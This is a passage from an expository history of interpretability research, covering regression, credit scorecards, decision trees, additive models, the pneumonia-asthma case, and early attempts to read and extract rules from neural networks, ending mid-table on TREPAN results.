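# Interpretability research from tabular models to deep networks: its history, and why it came late to images and text

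## What does it mean to interpret a model, and how does a table differ from an image or a text?

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that turns the description of a new case into a prediction, such as the chance that a patient will die of pneumonia or the name of the object in a photograph. Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can understand what such models do. For most of its history, the models were short formulas, scorecards and decision trees, and their inputs were rows of a table with named columns. Deep neural networks became the standard models for images and text in the years after 2012. Their individual inputs mean little on their own, and their internal parts have no names.

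The running examples are a patient record and a photograph. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Each record has 46 named columns, including age, asthma, heart rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count. The photograph is 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network that takes inputs of this size.

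### Models as fitted functions

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a model as a function b: Xᵐ → Y, where m is the number of input variables and Y is the set of possible answers. A learning procedure takes past cases with known outcomes and returns b. Usually somebody chooses the form of the function in advance but leaves some numbers in it, called parameters, open. Training sets the parameters so that the predictions for the past cases are as close as possible to the known outcomes.

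Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is about the simplest example. It gives each column a weight and adds up a score,

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₄₆x₄₆,

and converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of −2.2 means about one in ten, which is close to the share of these patients who died (10.86%). With one weight per column and the constant β₀, the model would have 47 parameters.

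A neural network is also a function with fitted parameters, but it stacks many simple functions in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, sums them, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function such as max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. In the notation of *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), layer i computes aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where a₀ is the input, φ is the non-linear function, and the weights W and constants b are the parameters. Training relies on the gradient, a list of derivatives that shows how the error would change if each parameter moved a little. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list efficiently. The training procedure then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error,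 and repeats the process. The 2012 network had eight layers of weights, 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, and its training took about ninety passes through 1.2 million images. It matters a good deal for explanation that the network's output is differentiable in its *inputs* as well as its parameters, so one can also compute how the output would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter.

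### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can read and follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a model that obeys domain-specific constraints, which make it easier for people to understand. Training applies these constraints by minimising the average error plus C times a penalty for being hard to read, where the constant C sets how much accuracy one would give up for a more readable model. For a decision tree, which is a flowchart of tests, the penalty can be the number of endpoints.

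A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. One such method is to train a small decision tree to copy a neural network's outputs, and then read the tree. Guidotti and colleagues call the rate of agreement between the two *fidelity*. They compute it like accuracy, but with the network's outputs in place of the true answers, so a tree that agrees with the network on 95 of 100 patients has a fidelity of 95%, even if both give the wrong answer for half of them. Another method is the saliency map, which takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input and displays it over a photograph as a heatmap. The bright areas show where a small change would alter the output most. Rudin and colleagues, who argue for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, compare this to an estate agent who tells a client that the price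 of a house comes from the roof and the backyard, without explaining how.

Both approaches can be used to understand the whole model (global interpretability) or one prediction (local interpretability), and the model's size often determines which is feasible. Caruana and colleagues fitted the same type of interpretable model to the pneumonia records and to a much larger hospital dataset with 3,956 columns, where the task was to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, each a curve or a small heatmap, and they preferred to show every term for a model of that size. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. Each can be inspected, but few people will ever read them all. For this model, they looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. One of the three, whom the model gave a 93% chance of readmission,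 had been an inpatient 19 times in the previous twelve months.

So "readable" needs some unpacking. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers used the word "interpretability" for quite different things, and separated three senses in which a model can be transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Doctors can do this with 2HELPS2B, a seizure score which, as AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022) reports, they can memorise just by knowing its name.
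- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. A branching point in a tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution; for modern deep networks Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee.

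A tree with ten thousand branching points can be decomposable without being simulatable, so Lipton does not call trees or linear models inherently interpretable. A large enough tree or linear model is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights that are easy to read can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other columns include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

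Decomposability also has a precondition: the inputs themselves must be individually interpretable. Blood pressure passes that test easily. A pixel is another matter.

### Tables and raw data

Rudin and colleagues describe two extremes of data. In tabular data, every variable is meaningful by itself, for example age, race, sex, number of past strokes or congestive heart failure. In raw data, such as images, sound files and text, a single pixel, bit or word is not useful on its own.

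A table differs from an image in what its columns mean, not in its layout. As *Deep Clustering of Tabular Data by Weighted Gaussian Distribution Learning* (2023) acknowledges, an image can be written as a vector of pixels and stored as a row in a table. The photograph then has 150,528 columns, and each can have a header, such as "green, row 112, column 87". But this header names a place, and what appears there changes from one photograph to the next (fur here, sky there), whereas the asthma column is about asthma in every row.

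A table also differs from an image in that its columns can be shuffled without changing the dataset, a property that *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) includes in its definition of tabular data. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph preserves all 150,528 numbers, but the dog is no longer visible, because most of what a person recognises in an image lies in the arrangement of the pixels. The design of the 2012 network builds in a related assumption, that the important dependencies are between pixels close together.

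Pixels also all record the same kind of value, an intensity, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes, while the columns of a table differ in type and range. This variety makes tables harder for neural networks to handle, but human readers need it. They can interpret it only through the column headers, which someone chose. Without a header, the value 100 in a clinical table could mean 100 kg or 100 ml (*Deep Learning within Tabular Data*, 2025).

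In the pneumonia data one can see how much work this somebody did. Among the 46 columns are "lung infiltrate", "pleural effusion" and "lobe or lung collapse", all findings from a chest X-ray. An X-ray is raw data. A trained person had looked at it, recognised what mattered, and reduced it to a few yes-or-no entries before any model came near it. A network that takes the X-ray itself as input has to do the recognising as well as the predicting, and the recognising happens inside, in units without headers. (This is also why medical records can turn up on both sides of the line. Rudin and colleagues list unprocessed ones as raw, yet recommend a classic interpretable model, one that adds up a curve for each column, for large collections of medical record data.)

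Text fits the raw category less neatly, because a word, unlike a pixel, has a dictionary meaning. But in a film review, "funny" counts in the film's favour after "very" and against it after "hardly", so giving the word a fixed weight would often mislead.

Lipton calls the raw inputs of deep networks "intuitively meaningful", in contrast to the heavily engineered inputs that linear models often need to compete, and Guidotti and colleagues suspect that people find images and texts even easier to understand than tables. The apparent conflict with Rudin's distinction is mostly a matter of scale, because people can easily understand a whole photograph but not one of its 150,528 numbers. The older methods give each variable a weight, a curve or a threshold, so they need each variable to be meaningful by itself.

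When people call a model of tabular data interpretable, they usually mean partly that it is sparse. The fewer columns it uses the better, because a person can keep only about seven things in mind at once. But Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels, and presumably nobody would.

### Four meanings of "high-dimensional"

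People often say that images are harder to interpret because they are high-dimensional. That term covers several properties that a dataset can have separately, as comparing a few datasets shows.

| Data | Input variables | One of them, taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia record | 46 | diastolic blood pressure |
| Readmission record | 3,956 | inpatient visits in the last 12 months |
| 32 × 32 colour thumbnail | 3,072 | the amount of green at one point |
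| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | the amount of green at one point |

In the plainest sense, high-dimensional means having many input variables. The thumbnail has fewer of them than the readmission record. Yet a doctor can say something sensible about any column of the record, and nobody can do that for a pixel of the thumbnail. Having many variables is therefore a separate property from having variables that lack individual meaning, even though the large photograph has both.

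People also call a model high-dimensional when it has many parameters, which is a property of the model rather than the data. A logistic regression that answers one yes-or-no question about the photograph would need 150,529 parameters, while the 2012 network has 60 million. A network can be opaque even when every column of the table it uses is clear. Caruana and colleagues recount that in the mid-1990s, researchers trained neural networks to predict deaths from pneumonia. They found the networks more accurate than the alternatives but judged them too risky to use on patients because they could not tell what the networks had learned.

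Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the images that actually occur, as opposed to all possible grids of colour. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it takes in about four times as many, and in d dimensions about 2ᵈ times as many, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate gives an estimate of d. For ImageNet, the collection used to train the 2012 network, the estimate was between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours were used. The method assumes that images are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods. Nobody knows whether this is true of real photographs, but the method gave roughly the right answer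 on artificial images generated from ten free numbers.

If the estimate is anywhere near right, photographs vary in about as many ways as the pneumonia record has columns. This helps explain why networks can learn from photographs at all. In experiments by Pope and colleagues, networks needed more training examples as the intrinsic dimension rose, while the number of pixels made little difference. A low intrinsic dimension is much less help to a person who wants to interpret the model, because the 26 to 43 directions don't come with names as the 46 columns did.

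### Two questions

Guidotti and colleagues observed in 2018 that the models recognised as interpretable (decision trees, rules and linear models) cannot be applied directly to images and text. Possible reasons are the number of inputs, their lack of individual meaning and the size of the network. If the inputs are the obstacle, researchers need better units of explanation than pixels, but if the network is the obstacle, they need simpler networks or some way to study the insides of complicated ones.

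The other question is why the newer field is so young. The first decision-tree algorithm dates from 1963, and several groups were training multilayer networks with backpropagation in the 1980s. Yet in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that there was still "no clear understanding of why" large image networks "perform so well". The label "explainable AI", or XAI, for research on explaining black boxes only came into use around 2016. Perhaps there was little reason to explain these networks until they worked. Or the research may be older than the label, since Rudin and colleagues trace XAI to work by Craven and Shavlik in 1995 on approximating a black box with a simpler model.

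## How did people read predictive models before deep learning?

For about two centuries, people who wanted to know how a predictive model worked could usually look at its parts. Depending on the type of model, they might find a coefficient, a curve, a sum of points or a path through a tree.

### Coefficients and points

Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, in a book on the orbits of comets. Carl Friedrich Gauss published his own version in 1809 and claimed to have used it since 1795. *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the roots of interpretable machine learning to this work.

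The method chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Suppose three patients aged 50, 60 and 70 stay in hospital for 4, 5 and 9 days. Their average age is 60 and their average stay is 6 days. We get the slope by multiplying each patient's deviation in age by their deviation in days, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared age deviations. The products add up to (−10)(−2) + (0)(−1) + (10)(3) = 50 and the squared age deviations add up to 200, so the slope is 0.25. Each extra year of age goes with another quarter of a day in hospital. With more columns the arithmetic gets longer, but each column still has one coefficient, which is the change in the prediction when that column rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

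In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a table for parole decisions that only required officials to count. He had compared the records of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois on 21 factors, including type of offence, work record and age. A man got one point for each factor that put him in a group with a lower than average rate of parole violations. Of the men with 16 points or more, 1.5% violated their parole, against 76% of those with four points or fewer. Every factor had the same weight, so officials only had to read the list of factors and the total.

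One of the 21 factors was "social type", with categories such as hobo, ne'er-do-well and farm boy. Anyone who reads the table can see this factor and object to it, but the table doesn't help them judge whether being a farm boy should earn a point.

Lenders built similar tables for loan applicants, and from the late 1950s the firm Fair, Isaac and Company sold them as scorecards. The scorecard below is an invented example. The applicant rents her home, has lived there for three years, started her job eight months ago and has never paid a bill late.

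| Item | Possible points | This applicant | Average near the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | under 1 year 5; 1 to 5 years 20; longer 35 | 5 | 24 |
| Home | rents 15; owns 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Time at address | under 2 years 10; 2 to 5 years 20; longer 35 | 20 | 22 |
| Late payments | two or more 5; one 30; none 50 | 50 | 38 |
| Total | pass mark 100 | 90 | 104 |

She has 90 points and needs 100, so the lender rejects her application. If she applies again in four months, she will get 20 points for her job instead of 5, and she will pass with 105.

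The points on a modern scorecard are typically the weights of a logistic regression, rescaled and rounded so that clerks can add them. If the designer decides that 20 points should double the odds of repayment, a ten-point difference changes them by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

### When the law asks for reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited US lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave applicants a right to the specific reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must say more than that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

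Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender may derive reasons from a score by comparing the applicant's points on each item with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The lender then reports the items with the largest shortfalls. The invented applicant is 19 points short on her job, 5 on her home and 2 on her address, so the letter would give length of employment as the first reason. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone.

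She could learn more from the scorecard itself. The lender has to name the item but doesn't have to explain how it counted, so she may never learn that four more months would have been enough. The subtraction works only because the score is a sum. If the effect of a short time in a job depended on the applicant's age, income and address together, there would be no single number of points she had lost for it.

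### Paths and rules

A decision tree makes its prediction for a patient through one sequence of tests, which a person can read from top to bottom. In *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bau (2024) gives the example of START, a casualty-sorting tree that ambulance crews can memorise and apply in seconds.

The best-known procedure for learning trees from data is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It tries every possible threshold in every column and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed. CART commonly measures mixture with the Gini index, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of a group that belongs to class k. The index equals the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, belong to different classes.

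Take 100 invented patients, of whom 10 die. Before any split, the index is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. Suppose 20 of them have a high level of urea in the blood and 6 of these die, while 4 of the other 80 die. The indices of the two groups are

1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42 and 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.095.

Weighted by group size, they average 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.095 = 0.16, an improvement of 0.02. A split by sex, with 6 deaths among 50 men and 4 among 50 women, would give 0.1792, an improvement of only 0.0008. CART therefore splits on urea, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Because it always takes the best next split and never revises earlier ones, the finished tree can be larger or less accurate than the best possible tree.

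People also wrote rules of this kind by hand. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules obtained from specialists) for choosing antibiotics. One of its several hundred rules was that a gram-negative, rod-shaped, anaerobic organism was *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts required to support it, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. If the doctor typed WHY in response to a question, the program printed the rule it was testing. Typing WHY again printed the rule that depended on the first rule's result. After the program reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it.

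MYCIN's explanations replayed the actual computation, so they were faithful, meaning they matched what the program had done. But they could omit the reason for a rule, as William Clancey, who worked on the system, described in 1983. One rule advised against tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule when asked to justify it, but not the medical reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. The rule's author knew the reason but had left it out of the program.

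### Curves

A linear model gives each column a straight line, and many medical measurements don't behave that way. A very low body temperature is dangerous and so is a very high one. One remedy is to cut the column into ranges and give each range its own weight, as a scorecard does. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed another in 1986, the generalized additive model, or GAM. In the notation of Caruana and colleagues,

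g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

where E[y] is the expected outcome and each fⱼ is a curve for one column. For a yes-or-no outcome, g turns the probability into a log-odds score, the same scale that logistic regression uses. If every curve is a straight line, the model *is* a logistic regression.

The original method for fitting the curves, backfitting, starts with rough curves and updates them one column at a time. For each column, it subtracts the other curves' predictions from the outcome and draws a smooth curve through what remains. It cycles through the columns until the curves stop changing.

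A sum of functions of one variable can't represent every function of several variables. For example, it can't express that cancer raises the risk more for a patient of 20 than for one of 80, because the cancer term has to be the same for both. Bau motivates the GAM with a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold, which he reads as showing that any function of several variables is such a sum. That reading is too strong, because the theorem also uses a second set of functions, applied to sums of the first, and a GAM doesn't have them.

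In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA²M, which adds terms for pairs of columns. Microsoft later distributed models of this type as "explainable boosting machines". The training procedure builds each curve from many very small decision trees that use only one column. It then searches for pairs of columns that together help predict the remaining errors, and adds the best ones. The pneumonia data has 1,035 possible pairs of columns, and the final model uses ten.

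The age curve of that model is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds by e^0.62 ≈ 1.9, so, leaving the pair terms aside, the model puts the odds of dying nearly twice as high for a patient of 86 as for an otherwise identical patient of 45.

### The pneumonia study

The pneumonia records came from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh to find out which patients doctors could safely treat at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Bruce Buchanan (who had earlier worked on MYCIN) and colleagues wrote that the ideal model would need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. Their program learned if-then rules from the data, for example that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk.

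Sending home a patient who then dies is far worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway, so they weighted the first error up to 80 times as heavily as the second. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the rules classed 35% of the test patients as low-risk, and 1% of these had died. That was about what the doctors wanted. The same rules classified only 45% of patients correctly, because they put so many survivors in the high-risk group.

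In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the 14,199 patients, using 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. They used each model to select a given share of patients as predicted survivors, then counted how many of these had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Showing reliably that any of them differed from logistic regression would have required at least tens of thousands of patients, and millions for some comparisons. The models differed much more in size. One used nine columns and ten parameters, while the neural network used all 46 columns and about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues called the network a black box and complained that it was difficult to inspect what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it.

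The rule that made the study famous comes from later accounts by Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural networks, and is not in either of these papers. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), he recalls that the rule-learning program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but said, after some thought, that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. The treatment works so well that fewer of them die.

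This was dangerous because a model that classes people with asthma as low-risk would recommend sending them home, without the treatment that had made them low-risk. Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They couldn't test it because their data covered only people in hospital, and a trial that sent severely ill patients home at random would have been unethical. The assumption looks false for people with asthma.

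The team could delete the asthma rule, and they could set logistic regression's negative weight for asthma to zero or make it positive. Nobody had found the pattern by looking inside the neural network, but Caruana and colleagues assume that a more accurate model trained on the same data had learned it too. The team could also have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients. However, they worried about similar patterns that no rule had revealed, such as one for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive care. So the project went ahead with logistic regression and other models that people could read.

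Estimates of how much accuracy they gave up vary. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The two scores match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a different group of 2,287 patients and counted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. With 1,601 training cases, their best network reached 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 cases, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their way of selecting columns had caused the drop. A set of 35 rules reached 0.851, which was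 not significantly different from the network's score. On the 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02.

So the doctors may have given up only a little accuracy for a model they could understand, at least judging by the comparison with the rules, though the story is usually told as if they gave up a lot. But small differences can matter at this scale. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point drop in admissions from emergency departments would save about $89 million a year across the United States.

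Doctors could use the Pneumonia Severity Index on paper. It predicts death from 20 findings and sorts patients into five classes. According to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, US guidelines prefer it for deciding whom to admit to hospital, and patients in the two lowest classes should stay at home.

### Finding and repairing the pattern in 2015

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained their additive models on the same patients, with the same division into training and test cases. They compared them with random forests and LogitBoost, which combine so many trees that nobody can follow the result. They did the same for the hospital readmission data. The AUCs were:

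| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On the pneumonia data, the readable models did at least as well as the unreadable ones, though the differences were small and the table includes no neural network.

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph where anyone could see that the model wrongly treated asthma as lowering the risk. An expert could remove that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Removing the term doesn't distort the average prediction, because the method shifts every term to average zero over the training patients.

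Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The 1990s team had noticed none of these patterns because the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the worry about undiscovered patterns had been justified.

Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training, and a warning in the 2015 paper helps explain why: removing a column changes the curves of those correlated with it. Wheezing or chronic lung disease could take over part of the asthma effect, where it would be harder to recognise. He prefers to keep the column, let the model learn the pattern where everyone can see it, and edit that pattern after training.

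Whether the pattern needs editing depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths among patients who receive normal care should count asthma as lowering the risk, because under normal care it does.

Some of the odd curves reflected how people had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was high at both ends but uninformative in the middle, because no patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues had mentioned this in a note under a table in 1997, but the graph made it hard to overlook.

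### Columns, terms and experts

All of this relied on a carefully prepared table. Trained staff at 78 hospitals had read each pneumonia patient's file and coded more than 250 findings. Clinical experts then chose the columns they knew or suspected were related to death from pneumonia, including the asthma column that the asthma rule depended on. They also divided the continuous columns into medically meaningful ranges.

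The number of terms also affects how easy a model is to read. The readmission model, trained on 195,901 patients, has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues argue that few of them, often fewer than a hundred, are relevant to any one patient, and that the highest-ranked terms give the main reasons for the prediction.

In the paper's data, about 9% of patients returned within 30 days, which corresponds to a score of −2.3. The patient with a 93% predicted risk has a score of about 2.6, almost 5 points above that average. The six terms shown are real contributions and give a fair idea of someone who is constantly in hospital, but they add up to only 1.5 points. More than two thirds of the difference comes from terms that the reader doesn't see.

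The reader also has to know the subject to make sense of the model. For a second high-risk patient, the six leading terms were all drugs, among them etoposide, doxorubicin and ondansetron. An oncologist would recognise aggressive chemotherapy and a cancer that may not be responding. Another curve shows that a few recent outpatient visits raise the risk of readmission, while 100 to 200 in a year lower it. This makes sense to a reader who knows that dialysis patients come to the hospital once or twice a week.

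Expert knowledge can also make a doubtful pattern look convincing. The pneumonia risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might come from changes in activity and health insurance at retirement, and the second from doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They also say that the second jump may be an artefact of the model, and propose training on other samples to see if it persists. The asthma rule was easier to catch because the doctors already believed the opposite. If the program had found an equally misleading pattern in the sodium level, perhaps nobody at the meeting would have objected.

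## What did researchers do to understand neural networks before 2012?

Researchers began studying what neural networks had learned as soon as they had trained networks to study. One of the 1986 papers that popularized backpropagation explains what the hidden units (the units between input and output) had learned in two networks. In the 1990s, a field developed around rule extraction, which turns a trained network into if-then rules or a decision tree. The networks were small, usually with a single hidden layer.

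### Reading weights by hand

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six zeros and ones. The row 100001 is symmetrical and 100100 isn't. A single position gives no evidence about the answer, so a scorecard with points for each position can't do this task. The network had two hidden units and learned the task after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows.

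One of the hidden units had these weights on the six positions:

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

Mirror-image positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so every symmetrical row adds up to zero. The unit also has a negative constant, which keeps it off when the sum is zero. The other hidden unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, so for an asymmetrical row, one of the two gets a positive sum, comes on and switches off the output. The weight sizes are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2, which gives each of the eight possible left halves a different sum that only its own mirror image can cancel. If all the weights were the same size, 100100 would also add up to zero and be classified as symmetrical.

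This is about as good as an explanation of a network can be, because it covers every possible input and anyone can check it on paper.

The second network in the paper learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit. Hinton (1986) points out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that this coding makes all pairs of people equally similar, so the inputs don't show who is old or who is Italian. The 24 person inputs fed into a layer of just six units. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, the network also got the remaining four right.

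To see why, Rumelhart and his co-authors drew the 24 weights of each of the six units as black and white rectangles, with the English people in one row and their Italian counterparts below. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, and a third the branch of the family. These are learned features, meaning properties of the data that a network represents internally, and the inputs did not include any of them. The paper describes only three of the six units. It also notes that the weights were easier to interpret because the training procedure shrank all of them by 0.2% after every update, so that only weights that reduced the error stayed large.

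Hinton thought one could list the people for whom a unit is active, which is easy with only 24 people, and so avoid the question of whether such a network understands what "old" means.

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, looked at activations instead of weights. In 1990 he trained a network to predict the next word in simple sentences made from 29 words. At each step the network received the current word and a copy of its hidden activations from the step before, which served as its memory. For each word, Elman averaged the activation of each of the 150 hidden units over all the word's occurrences, then used a clustering procedure to group words with similar averages. He didn't try to interpret the units one by one. The verbs separated from the nouns, and the nouns split into living and non-living things. The network received each word as an arbitrary code, so these groups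 could only have come from the order of the words.

A year later he used sentences with relative clauses and looked for the directions in which the hidden activations varied most. One of these directions, which spanned many units, represented whether the subject was singular or plural. The difference between singular and plural faded once the matching verb had appeared.

### Rules from single units

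Most researchers who wanted to explain networks in the 1990s instead looked for rules like the ones MYCIN had used. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject. The earliest is from 1988, and many appeared in the 1990s. The number then fell, but has risen again in recent years. Of the 81 methods in these papers, 78 explain the whole network and three explain single predictions.

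Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published the standard taxonomy of rule-extraction methods in 1995. Its best-known dimension is how much a method uses the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods write rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules about the inputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. The taxonomy also classifies methods by the form of the rules, the amount of computation needed to extract them, and whether the network needs special training. Its criteria for rule quality are accuracy, fidelity, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility, which in practice meant the number and length of the rules.

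*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) presents an early decompositional method. It assumes that every unit is nearly always fully on or fully off, so each unit can be read as a yes-or-no statement, and the task is to find when that statement is true. The obvious procedure, which the paper calls SUBSET, searches for every set of inputs whose weights together exceed the unit's threshold. But a unit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ sets of inputs. That is 128 sets for 7 inputs and about 70 trillion for 46, the number of columns in the pneumonia record. For an image of 784 black or white pixels, the number has 237 digits.

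Their own method avoids most of this work by treating similar weights as equal. In their example, a unit has a threshold of 10.9, three inputs (A, C and F) with weights near 6.1, and four inputs with weights near 1.1. One large weight plus all four small ones comes to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while any two large weights come to 12.2. So the small weights never matter, and the unit is on when at least two of A, C and F are true.

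They applied the method to DNA, for instance to recognise promoters, the places where a cell starts to read a gene. The extracted rules made no more errors on new sequences than the networks did. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky", because several still contained weighted sums, but found them far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 connections.

They also had the rare advantage of having built the network from biologists' existing rules, so most of its hidden units had names before training began. They relied on training not to change the units' meanings much. They acknowledged that networks that start from random weights violate the method's assumptions. Networks for images usually start from random weights.

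### TREPAN: learning a tree from the network's answers

A network will give an output for any input, including invented ones. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, used this to turn rule extraction from a search problem into a learning problem. A year later they presented TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The tree it grows is a surrogate model, a readable copy of the network, such as LIME would produce for single predictions two decades later. Applied to a network that predicts deaths from pneumonia, TREPAN would work like this:

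1. The network labels every training patient as a predicted survivor or a predicted death. These labels replace the true outcomes.
2. TREPAN invents more patients and has the network label them too. It draws a value for each column at random, following how common the values of that column are in the training data. For a branch that covers patients over 70 with high urea, it invents only patients who meet both conditions. An ordinary tree learner has few cases left near the ends of the tree, whereas TREPAN considered at least 1,000 before each split in the experiments.
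3. TREPAN grows the tree where growth promises the largest gain in fidelity. Each endpoint gets the score reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there. An endpoint that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and agrees on half scores 0.05, so it comes first.
4. To split an endpoint, TREPAN finds the best single test and then tries to add others, which gives an M-of-N test such as "at least 2 of: urea high, oxygen low, age over 70". Written as single tests, this condition would take up several branching points.
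5. A branch ends when the network almost certainly gives at least 95% of the cases there the same answer. The whole tree stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set to 15 branching points.

They tested this on four tasks and measured fidelity on cases not used in training. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard tree learner, to train ordinary trees on the true outcomes.

| Task | Input variables | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
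|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Votes in Congress | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Promoters in DNA | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
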